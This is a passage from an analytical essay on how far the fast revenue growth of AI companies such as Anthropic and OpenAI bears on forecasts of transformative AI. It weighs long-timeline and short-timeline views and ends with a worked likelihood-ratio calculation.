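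This argument differs from the extrapolation argument, which treats revenue as a sign of how capable AI has become. If a government gave Anthropic $50 billion with no conditions, the gift would not be evidence about the quality of Anthropic's models, but it could bring transformative AI closer by paying for compute. If Anthropic instead earned an extra $50 billion because its models had improved, and paid all of it out to shareholders, the revenue would be a sign of progress but wouldn't cause any more of it. Real revenue is usually both a sign of progress and a cause of more, and it is hard to tell how much it is of each.

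The distinction matters when it is unclear why sales are high. If customers are overestimating what AI does for them, their payments are a poor sign of capability, but the money still buys compute until they stop paying. Conversely, disappointing sales could make investors more cautious, which would slow the growth of compute and then model improvement.

The loop has weak points. More compute helps only if current methods can turn it into the abilities that AI still lacks, and people with long timelines often doubt this. The AI Futures Project also sees a significant chance that growth in the inputs to AI will soon slow, as companies run into limits on chip production, energy, investment and recruiting. Higher revenue can loosen some of these limits, but new chip factories still take time to build.

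Compute also limits revenue. One estimate from early 2026 was that Anthropic's compute would roughly triple in 2027 and again in 2028. For revenue to grow tenfold in each of those years, the company would have to more than triple its revenue per unit of compute each year. It has done something similar before. Its gross margin rose recently as the cost of serving customers fell from 62 cents to less than 30 cents per dollar of revenue, so each dollar of cost brought in about twice as much. If compute keeps the same price, tripling revenue per unit of compute would raise the margin to about 90 percent, and tripling it again would raise it to about 97 percent. Competitors would have a strong incentive to undercut Anthropic's prices long before margins got that high.

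Anthropic could instead move compute from research to serving customers. This would raise revenue for a while, but it would leave less compute for developing better models, which would weaken the loop that is supposed to keep revenue growing. Forecasters who rely on this loop also have to avoid counting it twice. Models such as the AI Futures Project's already include a projection of how much compute companies will have, based partly on expected revenue. If revenue grows as expected, the forecast already includes the extra compute it pays for, so only revenue above that expectation is a reason to expect faster progress from additional compute.

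## Why do people with long timelines also expect fast early revenue?

Most people with long timelines agree that AI is already useful. They expect some uses to spread quickly, but doubt that those uses will soon lead to AI that can do most human work. In their view, AI companies could therefore earn a great deal of money long before transformative AI arrives. How much revenue they expect, and how soon, depends on why their timelines are long.

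Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to change slowly however good AI becomes. Ege Erdil, a former researcher at Epoch AI, expects revenue growth to slow well before AI can do all remote work. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks current AI can't learn on the job the way humans do. Revenue has since grown faster than either Erdil's or Patel's forecast implied.

### Sales can start decades before deep change

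Narayanan and Kapoor split AI adoption into two stages. People first learn to use a product in their existing jobs. Organisations, laws and professional norms then change in response, which takes much longer. The first three columns of the table follow Narayanan's slides for a World Bank conference. The last column is an inference about revenue.

| Stage | Example | What slows it down | Likely effect on AI revenue |
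|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Large language models | Researchers crowd into the same ideas | None until someone builds a product |
| Products | AI code editor | Capable models can still be unreliable | First sales |
| Early use | Individuals make simple apps with AI | People need time to learn | Fast growth as people sign up and use AI more |
| Adaptation | Software tailored to each person | Organisations, laws and norms have to change | Further growth, possibly for decades |

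In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote at a machine learning conference, Narayanan (2026) compares adaptation to AI to the electrification of factories, which took about 40 years. Owners gained little from replacing the steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came only after they redesigned their factories around electric power. But throughout those 40 years, manufacturers could sell motors and power companies could sell electricity. Similarly, an AI company gets paid when a firm starts using its product, whether or not the firm has reorganised itself. Narayanan thinks adaptation to AI has barely begun.

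Chatbots and coding tools can spread quickly because they require little adaptation. A programmer can install a coding agent the day it is released, try it on a small task and discard the result if it fails the tests. A hospital that wants AI to diagnose patients has to connect it to medical records, work out who is liable for mistakes and perhaps wait for regulators. The programmer may therefore start paying for the same model years before the hospital does.

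In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that early enthusiasm is a poor guide to later adoption. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, but apparently took another year to reach 200 million. Almost a year after OpenAI added "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1 percent of users used them on any given day. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that AI companies can now release a new product to everyone at once, whereas in the 1990s people had to wait for affordable computers before they could use the internet. They think this has made diffusion only slightly faster. Immediate release probably matters more for revenue than for diffusion, because a company can sell a better model to its existing customers straight away.

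AI has spread fastest in software engineering. Narayanan estimates that coding and debugging made up only about a third of the job. The rest is deciding what to build, then testing it, integrating it and taking responsibility for it. If AI did the coding and debugging instantly and changed nothing else, engineers would finish the same work in two-thirds of the time, so their output would rise by at most half. Companies would still need engineers. But if an engineer costs $150,000 a year, a third of the job is worth $50,000, so an employer could pay thousands of dollars for AI and still profit.

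Unreliability is one reason for slower adoption elsewhere. An agent that succeeds on 70 percent of tasks is easy to use if it always succeeds on the same ones, since a firm can give it only those. If it has a 30 percent chance of failing on any task, someone has to check everything. Narayanan's team tested models that three leading companies had released over roughly two years. Accuracy rose sharply in that time, but reliability improved by only five or ten percentage points.

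Narayanan nevertheless expects AI to transform the economy over a couple of decades even if models stop improving, because firms and governments will gradually remove the obstacles to using it. AI revenue could therefore grow for a long time without better models. The argument doesn't imply a particular growth rate, and Narayanan and Kapoor do not appear to have published a forecast of AI company revenue. In 2025, a reader of their newsletter objected that these revenue trends were among the fastest ever and that the two were probably underestimating diffusion.

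Fast revenue growth and limited use coexist today. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a US Federal Reserve staff paper by Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), found that the companies producing AI models had grown extremely fast and made up a noticeable part of the software industry's output. Yet most firms used AI lightly or not at all, and its effect on national productivity seemed small. Individuals also used it lightly. According to Narayanan's 2025 slides, about 40 percent of US adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. In *When will average people feel AI's impact?*, the AI researcher Lambert (2026) calls AI a rounding error in everyday life and thinks the revolution it has started could take a century.

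These findings show that revenue can grow quickly while diffusion is shallow, but they do not show that diffusion will stay slow as AI improves, a claim that people with short timelines dispute. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, rejects the claim that advanced AI would be slow to diffuse. Both sides could have expected limited use in 2026, because they disagree about AI more advanced than that of 2026.

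### Erdil's argument from slowing growth

In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, Erdil (2025) says revenue trends are probably the most reliable ones to extrapolate when estimating timelines. His median estimate is still about 20 years until AI can do all remote work.

Erdil estimates when AI revenue could match the wages paid worldwide for jobs that people can do from home. Workers receive about 60 percent of US output as pay, and these jobs account for 46 percent of US wages, or about $7.4 trillion a year. The United States produces around a quarter of world output, so multiplying by four gives about $30 trillion. Erdil lowers this to $20 trillion because most other countries have fewer such jobs. He then extrapolates the revenue of NVIDIA, the main maker of AI chips, which sells to both AI companies and large technology firms. At a constant growth rate, NVIDIA's revenue would reach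 $20 trillion in seven or eight years.

Simple extrapolation therefore suggests that AI could do all remote work within about ten years. Erdil gives this a probability of only about 30 percent, mainly because he expects growth to slow. From early 2023 until he wrote in April 2025, NVIDIA's annualised revenue rose by about $20 billion each quarter, so its percentage growth was already falling. If that revenue kept rising by $80 billion a year, it would take about 250 years to reach $20 trillion, which Erdil considers far too pessimistic. He prefers a projection in which the growth rate falls by about 30 percent each time revenue doubles.

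Even this moderate slowdown makes a large difference. Revenue of $160 billion has to double seven times to reach $20 trillion. If every doubling takes a year, that is seven years. If the growth rate falls by 30 percent with each doubling, every doubling takes 1 / 0.7 ≈ 1.43 times as long as the one before, and the total is

1 + 1.43 + 2.04 + 2.92 + 4.16 + 5.95 + 8.50 ≈ 26 years

Revenue still quadruples in the first two and a half years. Someone with Erdil's view should therefore expect very fast growth at first, then a long period of slower growth.

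His precedent is the internet. By his figures, the revenue of internet companies doubled every year on average from 1990 to 2000, from less than $1 billion to $800 billion. In the 25 years since, it has doubled at most twice after inflation. An investor in 1999 would have seen nine years of rapid growth just before it slowed by a factor of ten.

AI might avoid a similar slowdown if it started to improve itself. Many people with short timelines expect AI to take over writing AI software and speed up progress dramatically, without needing many more chips. Erdil thinks shortages of computing power and real-world data would probably prevent this. He sees about a 10 percent chance that, at some point within a decade, software progress will speed up tenfold for at least a few months while the stock of chips no more than doubles. He expects explosive growth eventually, but only after AI has automated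 much of the economy. In his view, AI revenue has to grow until then without a large boost from AI improving itself.

Erdil also attributes revenue growth up to 2025 to the growing number of chips. The industry earned roughly $10,000 a year for each H100 (a standard NVIDIA AI chip) or its equivalent, about the same as world output per person. This figure had not risen since ChatGPT appeared, even though models had become much more capable. If companies earn a fixed amount per chip, revenue will grow as fast as they can install chips, whether or not AI is getting closer to replacing people. The recent fall in Anthropic's cost of serving customers is some evidence against a fixed amount per chip, since it suggests the company now earns more from the same computing power.

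### Patel on selling one skill at a time

Patel's timeline is long for a different reason. He thinks AI companies are training useful skills into their models one by one because the models cannot learn them on the job. *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (Patel, 2025) describes a supply chain of firms that build practice environments in which models learn to navigate a web browser or make financial models in Excel. He argues that most of this effort would be pointless if AI were about to learn on the job as people do.

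Patel illustrates the problem with a conversation between a biologist and an AI researcher. The biologist had been looking at slides to decide whether a dot was a macrophage (a kind of immune cell) or just looked like one. The researcher replied that AI companies could easily train a model to do that. Patel argues that a human assistant would not need one special training programme for how a laboratory prepares its slides and another for the next small task. Most jobs are full of such tasks, and they change from day to day.

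Some skills, however, are valuable in thousands of firms. A company that trains a model to use spreadsheets pays for the training once and can sell the result to every spreadsheet user. Each widely useful skill can therefore raise revenue quickly, even though the AI still cannot learn the details of any particular job. Coding is the clearest example. In a newsletter on Anthropic's surge in early 2026, the technology analyst Evans (2026) begins his explanation by observing that coding agents really work.

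Patel expects AI companies to earn hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030 without having automated all knowledge work. He expects AGI in a decade or two, and defines it as AI that can completely automate 95 percent of knowledge-work jobs. His range starts earlier than the long-timeline view, so he only partly represents that view.

Patel also treats low revenue as evidence that AI lacks important abilities. Knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, and he argues that customers would spend trillions on AI that could replace them. He wrote that revenue was four orders of magnitude (a factor of 10,000) too low. This was an exaggeration, because OpenAI and Anthropic had a combined run rate of about $30 billion at the end of 2025, and Erdil's $20 trillion is about 670 times as much. But the gap was still enormous, and low prices can explain only part of it, since AI that did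 all remote work for a tenth of the wages would still bring in $2 trillion.

By the end of September 2026, the combined run rate had risen to about $121 billion, and $20 trillion was only about 165 times that. Patel's argument weakens as this ratio falls. People with short timelines usually emphasise how fast revenue is growing, whereas Patel emphasises how small it is compared with the work AI has yet to do.

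### Is low revenue only a delay?

Patel rejects the idea that revenue could be low despite very capable models because firms need time to adopt a new technology, and calls it "cope". Employers hire people all the time, even though a new employee takes months to become useful and may turn out to be a mistake. Human-level AI should be much easier to take on, because it could read all of a company's messages and documents within minutes, and an employer could use many copies of a model that had already worked well.

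Patel and Narayanan both have longer timelines than most AI executives, but they disagree about why change is slow. Narayanan thinks that even very capable AI would spread slowly, while Patel thinks it would spread quickly and concludes from the limited use of today's AI that today's AI is not yet very capable.

In *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (February 2026), Patel put his argument to Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. Amodei answered that AI spreads much faster than earlier technologies, but not instantly. He described two fast exponential trends, one in what models can do and one in how widely customers use them, with the second somewhat behind the first. Anthropic's coding agent is very easy to set up, yet start-ups adopt it many months before large companies do. A large company has to get approval from its lawyers and security staff, persuade managers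 who know little about AI, and plan a rollout to perhaps 3,000 developers.

This delay explains only part of the gap. Amodei agreed that AI had not yet reached the level he calls "a country of geniuses in a data center", and said that everyone in the room would know if it had. So both men accepted that AI lacked some abilities, but they disagreed about how soon it would gain them and whether it needed to learn on the job to do so. Amodei gave a 90 percent chance of reaching his "country of geniuses" within ten years and had a hunch that it would take only one to three.

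Amodei also thought that existing methods were enough to generate trillions of dollars of revenue, even if models never learned on the job as people do. He runs a company that sells AI, so he has an interest in this being true. But if he is right, very high revenue would not show that models had gained the ability Patel considers essential. Amodei, one of the best-known proponents of short timelines, therefore agreed with Patel that AI can make a great deal of money without human-like learning, though he thought it could make much more than Patel expected by 2030.

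Amodei was less certain about revenue than about the technology. He thought trillions of dollars in revenue might follow one or two years after a "country of geniuses" existed, and could imagine a delay of five years, although he doubted it. This uncertainty affected how much computing power he was willing to buy. He said Anthropic would go bankrupt if it bought enough for revenue of $1 trillion a year and earned only $800 billion. On his account, low revenue does not rule out very capable AI, since sales could lag behind it by years.

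### How much could present-day AI earn?

A rough calculation shows how much money AI could bring in without becoming more capable. Assume that the world has 1 billion knowledge workers, that 40 percent of them use paid AI at work, and that they or their employers spend an average of $1,000 a year on each user:

1 billion × 0.40 × $1,000 = $400 billion a year

The first number is a round guess. It fits Erdil's estimate of wages for remote work, since $20 trillion divided among 1 billion people is $20,000 each, a plausible global average. The second number matches the share of US adults who used generative AI in 2025, but many of them did not pay for it, and most countries are poorer than the US.

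The $1,000 is the least certain of the three. It equals 5 percent of a $20,000 wage, so AI would have to save about two hours in a 40-hour week to be worth the price. Narayanan's slides suggest that the average user was not saving that much in 2025. They put the gain in US labour productivity at no more than 0.875 percentage points. If all of that gain came from 40 percent of workers, they became only about 2 percent more productive on average. The estimate therefore assumes that people will use AI more than they did in 2025, or for more valuable work.

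Average spending can still be high if some customers spend a lot. Tunguz, in *We Are All Junior Talent Now*, a post on an investor's blog, reports that Anthropic has more than 11,900 customers who each spend over $100,000 a year. If 30 million programmers each used $5,000 of AI a year, they alone would generate $150 billion in annual revenue.

Halving both the share of users and their spending reduces the estimate to $100 billion. In the excessreturnspod interview, Azhar estimated that customers were already paying more than that, at $175 billion a year for June 2026. If 60 percent of knowledge workers spent $2,000 each, the total would be $1.2 trillion. Hundreds of billions of dollars is therefore a reasonable estimate for present-day AI, though it could be higher.

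The same calculation shows how diffusion can make revenue grow several-fold a year. Suppose that 10 percent of knowledge workers use paid AI and spend $250 each, or $25 billion in total. Two years later, 40 percent of them spend $1,000 each, or $400 billion in total. The number of users and the spending per user have each quadrupled, so revenue has grown 16-fold, or 4x a year, even though the AI has not improved. In reality, AI improved a great deal between 2024 and 2026, and much of the new spending went to products that did not exist at the start. The example shows only that growth of this size doesn't require transformative AI to be near.

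But diffusion of this kind cannot sustain such growth for long. At 3x a year, spending would rise from $175 billion to $400 billion in about nine months, around March 2027. Someone who believes the $400 billion estimate and expects AI to improve little should expect growth to slow sharply during 2027.

### What would count against each view?

If a long timeline is compatible with any amount of revenue, it predicts nothing about revenue. A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter made a broader version of this complaint, asking what could refute their thesis that AI is a normal technology if both slow and fast diffusion count as normal. Narayanan and Kapoor call the thesis "almost tautological" for people who share their understanding of how technology affects society, and write that a new breakthrough should not make anyone more sceptical of it. But in their original essay for the Knight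 First Amendment Institute, they promise predictions that can show whether AI is behaving like a normal technology, and they accept that they are more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself.

The complaint is partly right, because Narayanan and Kapoor did not forecast revenue and so cannot claim the growth of 2026 as a success. But their position does rule out some outcomes, such as hospitals, courts and government offices reorganising their work around AI by 2030 and national productivity rising sharply as a result. That would mean the process they expect to take decades had taken a few years. High revenue from software companies alone would count against their position much less.

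A very large AI industry would not by itself contradict long timelines either. *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor et al., 2025), a joint statement by the two teams, envisages AI still failing at routine tasks through at least 2029 while having an economic impact comparable to the internet's. Based on Erdil's figures for internet companies, that could mean AI revenue of trillions of dollars a year.

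Erdil's position is easier to test. He wrote that he would be surprised if AI revenue kept at least doubling every year for the next eight years. He put the industry's revenue in April 2025 in the low tens of billions of dollars. If it was $20 billion, eight doublings would take it to about $5 trillion in 2033. Azhar's figure of $175 billion for June 2026 implies about three doublings in the first 14 months, which is faster than the pace Erdil doubted would last, although the two estimates may not cover the same spending. Erdil could still be right, because revenue would have to double about five more times by 2033 to reach $5 trillion, but his forecast now depends on a slowdown that has not yet happened.

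Patel's view would be hard to defend if AI companies earned trillions of dollars by 2030 with models that still could not learn on the job, because customers would be paying for far more work than he thinks a fixed set of skills can do. Revenue stuck at $30 billion would also have counted against his forecast, and would have fit the plateau view better. Amodei, by contrast, will have been wrong about diffusion if AI companies are still not earning trillions five years after a "country of geniuses" exists. If none exists by 2036, he will have been wrong about a forecast he gave a 90 percent probability.

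## What can change AI revenue without changing how near transformative AI is?

An AI company's revenue is the product of three factors:

revenue = computing capacity × share of it used to serve customers × revenue per unit of capacity used

This equation holds by definition, regardless of how good the models are. A company can raise its revenue by renting more chips or by taking chips from its researchers, and neither makes the models it already sells more capable. Better models raise revenue per unit of capacity, but so do higher prices, weaker competitors and more efficient chips.

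If capacity triples in a year while revenue grows tenfold, as in the earlier projection for Anthropic, the other two factors must together rise by a factor of 10 / 3 ≈ 3.3. If the company was already using 40 percent of its capacity to serve customers, using all of it would multiply revenue by 2.5, but the company could do this only once and would have to stop developing new models. The rest of the increase has to come from earning more per unit of capacity.

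### How long can revenue outgrow capacity?

Rough figures for Anthropic show how quickly this becomes difficult. The industry usually measures capacity by the electric power that data centres draw. Dylan Patel, founder of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, puts Anthropic at just under 2 gigawatts at the start of 2026 and above 5 at the end (*Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world’s compute by 2028*, 2026). He says that AI companies have used about 40 percent of their capacity to serve customers and the rest for research and training. If Anthropic had 4 gigawatts in September, its run rate of $71 billion came to about $44 million for each megawatt that served customers, which is within his estimate of $30 million to $50 million.

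The table shows what would follow if Anthropic's capacity tripled and its revenue grew tenfold every year.

| September | Capacity | Annual revenue | Revenue per megawatt used, if 40% serves customers | Revenue per megawatt used, if all of it does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 4 GW | $71 billion | $44 million | – |
| 2027 | 12 GW | $710 billion | $148 million | $59 million |
| 2028 | 36 GW | $7.1 trillion | $493 million | $197 million |
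| 2029 | 108 GW | $71 trillion | $1.6 billion | $657 million |

Dwarkesh Patel guesses that a gigawatt could run AI equivalent to about a million white-collar workers. At $100,000 each, those workers would earn $100 million per megawatt. By 2028 Anthropic would have to earn almost five times that per megawatt, or twice that if it gave up all research. Future chips will do more work per megawatt, so revenue per megawatt could exceed the $100 million his guess implies. But customers who can hire people, or buy a slightly worse AI, will not pay several times as much for the same work.

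Capacity cannot keep tripling for long either. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic probably had 15 to 20 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If their compute quadruples every year while the world's triples, they will be using about 80 percent of the world's compute within five years. After that, their compute can grow only about as fast as the world total. For it to keep quadrupling, global investment in AI chips and data centres, already close to $1 trillion a year, would have to more than double annually.

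In a single year, though, revenue can outgrow capacity by even more than in the example. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was 14 times that of a year earlier, while the cost of computing to serve customers rose by only 135 percent. Revenue per dollar spent on this computing therefore rose about sixfold. Better models probably explain much of the increase, but hardware helped too. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimated in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing power had grown 2.6-fold. A company that runs the same model on better chips can serve more customers and earn more, so its revenue growth overstates progress in what AI can do.

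### Falling prices

Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 model could score 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, a newer model did as well for $0.0004. The cost falls 75-fold a year when a level of performance is new, but only 4.7-fold a year after two years. They suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new ability before competition and better technology drive the price down.

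If customers bought 13 times as many answers of the same quality and paid a thirteenth as much for each, revenue would stay the same although AI was doing 13 times as much work, so revenue would understate how useful AI had become. But cheaper AI can also raise revenue. If the price halves and customers use three times as much, spending rises by half even though the model has not improved, so revenue growth overstates progress in capability. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports that the cost of compute is plummeting but usage is rising faster, so total spending keeps climbing.

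The 13-fold figure also exaggerates how much revenue companies lose to falling prices, because many customers move to better models as they appear. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) used 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models to build price indices, and found that prices adjusted for quality fell by about half in a year. The price of a completed task stopped falling, because newer "reasoning" models generate much more text for each task, which cancelled out the lower price per word. Other estimates of the price decline, cited in *The Price of Progress* (2025), range from about 3-fold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and the level of performance. Zhu's result for completed tasks is the most relevant here, because revenue depends on what customers pay to get a task done. It suggests that falling prices have held revenue back only modestly.

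### Competition

The most a customer will pay for a model is the extra value it provides over the next-best option. Suppose a leading model would save a firm $1 million a year and a free model would save it $900,000. Running costs aside, the firm would pay at most $100,000 a year for the leading model. Revenue from the firm would then be at most a tenth of what AI is worth to it.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are often this next-best option. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open models for a home computer trail the leading models by a year or less, which makes it hard to keep charging for a fixed level of ability. The economist Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, considers this threat smaller than it looks, because the leading companies' models are also getting cheaper to run at any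 given level of performance. Lower running costs may well help those companies keep their customers, but if they do so by cutting prices, most of the benefit still goes to the customers.

Dylan Patel believes that users already get most of the value of AI models. Meta, for example, once accounted for as much as 10 percent of Anthropic's business, according to rumour. He thinks Meta gains far more from using the models to improve its advertising than Anthropic earns by selling them. He offers no measurement, but revenue can clearly differ between firms much more than capability does. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the combined AI revenue of China's six leading AI firms at about 10 percent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's, although Patel considers Chinese models not far behind. Chinese firms also have much less compute with which to serve customers, so anyone who judged Chinese AI by its revenue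 would badly underestimate it.

Progress at one company can reduce another's revenue. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, links Anthropic's slowdown in the third quarter of 2026 to a period when its models were weaker relative to competitors', as users disliked several of its releases and OpenAI had an impressive one.

Competition could also weaken. Dylan Patel expects OpenAI and Anthropic to control most of the world's usable computing power by the end of 2028 if nothing slows them down. They might then be able to charge more for the same models, which would raise revenue without any progress in AI.

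### Shortages of chips

A company that runs out of capacity sells less than its customers want to buy. In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, an analyst explains that Anthropic would then have to limit usage, delay new customers or buy scarcer and perhaps more expensive compute. Capacity was a constraint in 2026. In April, Axios expected the largest cloud companies to invest nearly $700 billion that year, but still concluded that the industry was not buying enough compute to meet demand. By May, according to Epoch AI, the price of renting AI chips had risen about 30 percent.

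New supply of computing power arrives slowly. Cahn's late-2025 Sequoia essay, *AI in 2026*, predicted delays because a data centre takes about two years to build and TSMC, the main manufacturer of advanced chips, had been cautious about expanding. TSMC's revenue had grown by 50 percent since 2022, but its investment in new capacity had grown by only 10 percent.

When computing capacity is short, an AI company has to turn customers away, so its revenue understates demand. When new data centres open, the company can serve those customers, and revenue jumps even if the models haven't improved. Someone who looks only at annual growth multiples could mistake that jump for a breakthrough.

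### Demand that may not last

Some customers may be paying for AI that they will later give up, so revenue may overstate what AI can do for them. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) reported in June that companies were starting to question their AI bills. It cited a Bain survey of nearly 1,000 companies, in which 40 percent reported cost savings below 10 percent. Even small savings can justify the bill, though. A company that saved 5 percent on costs of $100 million would gain $5 million, a good return on $1 million of AI spending. Anthropic's revenue run rate also rose from about $47 billion in May to $81 billion at the end of October, so growth from other customers more than offset any cutbacks.

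Anthropic's customers could leave quickly. According to Kahn, about 80 percent of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay by use, and many contracts let customers reduce usage or leave with little or no notice. In June, customers had committed to only about $10.8 billion of future purchases, less than Anthropic earned in the second quarter. This makes Anthropic's future revenue uncertain, but it also makes current revenue better evidence that customers find the product valuable, because most of them are free to stop paying.

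Demand from start-ups that pay for AI with investors' money is more fragile, because they will stop buying if investors lose interest, even if the AI works as well as before. It is hard to tell how much revenue comes from such firms, but losing even a fifth of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined run rate would be small compared with its more than fifty-fold rise since the start of 2024.

Sceptics also worry about circular deals, in which an investor's money comes back to it as sales. When Microsoft invests in OpenAI and OpenAI spends the money on Microsoft's cloud services, Microsoft's revenue rises but OpenAI's does not. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* puts OpenAI's reported 2025 costs at $34 billion, against revenue of about $13 billion, and close to half of those costs were payments to Microsoft. Such deals are a serious problem for anyone who extrapolates the sales of cloud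 providers or chip makers, as Erdil does with NVIDIA, because part of the growth may be investors' money. They are a much smaller problem for extrapolating the revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic.

An AI company's revenue would be inflated if its investors bought its products mainly to support it. This could happen at Anthropic, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft are its suppliers, investors, competitors and customers all at once (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). But Anthropic no longer needs investors' money to cover its current bills. Mowshowitz reports that it had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion, and that it took in $3.9 billion more cash than it spent in the first half of 2026. Its suppliers may become more important as lenders, since Broadcom, Google and Amazon could provide up to $77 billion in financing for its future infrastructure.

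### Short timelines with modest revenue

Low revenue can also mislead forecasters, because an AI company may gain more from using its best models than from selling them. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* includes an October 2026 estimate that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at customer prices, was doubling roughly every month. None of this use counts as revenue. Mowshowitz describes Anthropic's core business plan as "closing the loop", meaning AI that improves itself. A company that achieved this might keep its strongest models to itself for a while to extend its lead. Revenue would then understate capability most when transformative AI was closest.

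Companies could also move capacity from serving customers to research and training. Suppose a company has 20 gigawatts and earns $100 billion a year from each gigawatt that serves customers. If it cuts the share serving customers from 40 to 30 percent, its annual revenue falls from $800 billion to $600 billion, while its capacity for research and training rises from 12 to 14 gigawatts. Dylan Patel expects AI companies to make this kind of choice increasingly often, because their boards will see building AGI as more profitable than selling today's models. He acknowledges that most people expect the opposite.

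He also thinks the shift began in 2026, because Anthropic kept adding compute while its monthly revenue gains levelled off. Anthropic's finances are consistent with this. It spent $5.6 billion on compute in the second quarter, according to Forlini, and nearly $10 billion in the third, according to Epoch AI. Compute spending rose by about three-quarters while revenue rose by a little under half, so revenue per dollar of compute fell from just over $2 to about $1.70.

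Other changes could have had the same effect as the shift that Dylan Patel calls "self-evident". Anthropic may have earned less from each unit of capacity because its rivals had improved. It may also have paid more for compute. Patel reports that SpaceX charges $25 million to $40 million per megawatt, compared with the usual $10 million to $15 million.

The split of Anthropic's computing between customers and research is uncertain. Kahn reports that Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on serving customers and $9.7 billion on research computing in the first half of 2026, which would make the customers' share about 20 percent. If the $9.7 billion is instead the total, which would fit Forlini's quarterly figure better, the share was about 25 percent. Both shares are well below Dylan Patel's 40 percent, though he also counts capacity that Amazon uses to run Anthropic's models.

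Regulation can reduce revenue without slowing research. Dwarkesh Patel worries that a government might make companies wait six months before releasing a model but let them keep using it internally. Limits on building data centres, however, slow research as well as sales.

Dylan Patel argues that safety concerns and regulation were already keeping the best models off the market in 2026, and one of his examples is an OpenAI model called Astra. But Reuters reported in September that OpenAI had shelved the model after its own safety tests, and by mid-November Epoch AI had tested a newer version, GPT-6.2 Astra. Patel also says OpenAI was not using the unreleased model widely inside the company, so it was probably doing little to speed up research. At the current pace, a delay of a few months hides only a modest amount of progress, though it could hide much more if AI began to accelerate its own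 development.

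## How much should several-fold annual growth shift the odds?

Many things affect revenue, so no view about timelines implies one exact growth rate. Each view makes some rates more probable than others, and the likelihood ratio compares how probable each view made the rate that occurred. The calculation below uses invented probabilities to show which assumptions matter, so its result is not an estimate of the real odds.

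### A worked example

Suppose each view's forecast is a normal distribution over the natural logarithm of the annual growth multiple, so that doubling and halving are changes of equal size. Each distribution has a standard deviation of 0.5, which puts about two-thirds of the probability within a factor of 1.65 of the median. The median growth multiples are 4x for the short-timeline view, 2.5x for the long-timeline view and 1.3x for the plateau view.

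In 2025, the combined run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $6.5 billion to $30 billion, or about 4.6x on these rounded figures. The height of each curve at a growth multiple g, relative to its peak at the median m, is

exp(−(ln g − ln m)² / (2 × 0.5²))

| View | Median | Middle two-thirds of the probability | Relative height at 4.6x |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-timeline | 4x | 2.4x to 6.6x | 0.962 |
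| Long-timeline | 2.5x | 1.5x to 4.1x | 0.475 |
| Plateau | 1.3x | 0.8x to 2.1x | 0.041 |

For the long-timeline view, ln 4.6 − ln 2.5 is 0.61, and exp(−0.61² / 0.5) is about 0.475. The three curves have the same spread, so their peaks are equally high and dividing one relative height by another gives the likelihood ratio. The short-timeline view's likelihood ratio is 0.962 / 0.475 ≈ 2.0 against the long-timeline view and 0.962 / 0.041 ≈ 23 against the plateau view.

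Someone who gives the short-timeline view a 20 percent chance and considers the long-timeline view the only alternative has prior odds of 1 to 4. Growth of 4.6x roughly doubles those odds, raising their probability of a short timeline to about 34 percent.

Someone with long timelines could reasonably use a median of 3.5x instead of 2.5x if they expect coding tools and chatbots to spread very quickly before harder uses slow them down. The likelihood ratio then falls to about 1.1, and the 20 percent rises to only 22 percent. The observation and the short-timeline curve haven't changed, so almost all of the earlier update depended on how much growth someone with long timelines expected in 2025.

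When two curves have the same spread, the evidence is neutral at the geometric mean of their medians. With medians of 4x and 2.5x, that is √(4 × 2.5) ≈ 3.2x, so the 3.1x growth in 2024 would have left this person's odds almost unchanged. Reaching either of Kokotajlo's thresholds for 2026 wouldn't settle much either. Growth of 4x, his threshold for shorter timelines, gives a likelihood ratio of 1.6 to 1 in favour of a short timeline, and growth of 2x, his threshold for longer ones, gives about 2.4 to 1 in favour of a long timeline.

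The strength of the evidence also depends on the spread of each side's forecast. If both sides had been more confident, with a standard deviation of 0.3, growth of 4.6x would favour the short-timeline view by 7 to 1. With a standard deviation of 1, it would favour that view by only 1.2 to 1. So people who say they have no idea how much revenue will grow next year can't treat the result as strong evidence.

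### The plateau view loses the most

The earlier example with three hypotheses started from 20 percent for the short-timeline view, 50 percent for the long-timeline view and 30 percent for the plateau view. With the curves above, growth of 4.6x changes these to about 43, 54 and 3 percent. If the long-timeline median is 3.5x, they become 30, 68 and 2 percent. The plateau view loses most of its probability in both cases, and in the second, that loss accounts for nearly all of the short-timeline view's gain.

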